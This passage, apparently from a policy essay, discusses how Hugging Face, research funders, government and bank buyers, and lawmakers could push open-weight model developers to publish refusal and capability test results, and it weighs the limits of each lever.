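Hugging Face could require a report with refusal results, a capability test and a contact before listing a new model. It could easily check that the report exists, but would need staff and computing power to check that it is true. Casper and colleagues note that such platforms already struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. Hugging Face could apply the requirement only to large or popular models, and let someone who retrains a model link to the original report and describe what changed.

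A developer could publish its weights elsewhere, but it would lose a convenient way to reach users. Hugging Face may also hesitate, because it depends on people uploading models and its chief executive is a prominent defender of open models. Companies that run open-weight models as a service could also ask for the report before offering a model and add a filter if the results were poor.

Funders have more influence over universities. They could require teams that receive a grant or time on a public supercomputer to publish the tests, and could provide money to pay for them. Özcan and colleagues also want funders to support safe research environments and better methods for evaluating releases. Funding conditions would not affect a company that pays for its own training.

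Buyers could influence some of those companies. A government or bank could refuse to use any model, American or Chinese, whose developer had not published the required results. This would give developers who sell services or support a financial reason to comply. Published results would also be a better guide to a model's safeguards than its country of origin, on which the House chairmen base their advice on federal contracts. Lawmakers could also offer compliant developers some protection from lawsuits. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights, which a government could limit to developers who meet the standard.
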